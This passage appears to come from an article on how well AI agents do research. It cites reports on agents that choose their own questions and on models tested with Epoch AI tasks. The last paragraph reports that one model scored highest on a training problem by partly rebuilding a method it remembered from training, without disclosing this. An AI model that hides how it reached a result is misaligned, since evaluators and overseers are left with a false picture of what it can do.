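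That doesn't mean the agents have learned to judge open questions. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute says that in some projects AI proposes and tests its own ideas, while people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. A company can therefore speed up its research a great deal by having people supply the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

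Agents have done less well in tests without that help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) described an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers to be around the level of a conference workshop and rated their novelty low. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

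Epoch also gave its training problem to two newer models whose training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 also began to build it but abandoned it after several negative experiments, although the human researchers had already shown that the method works.
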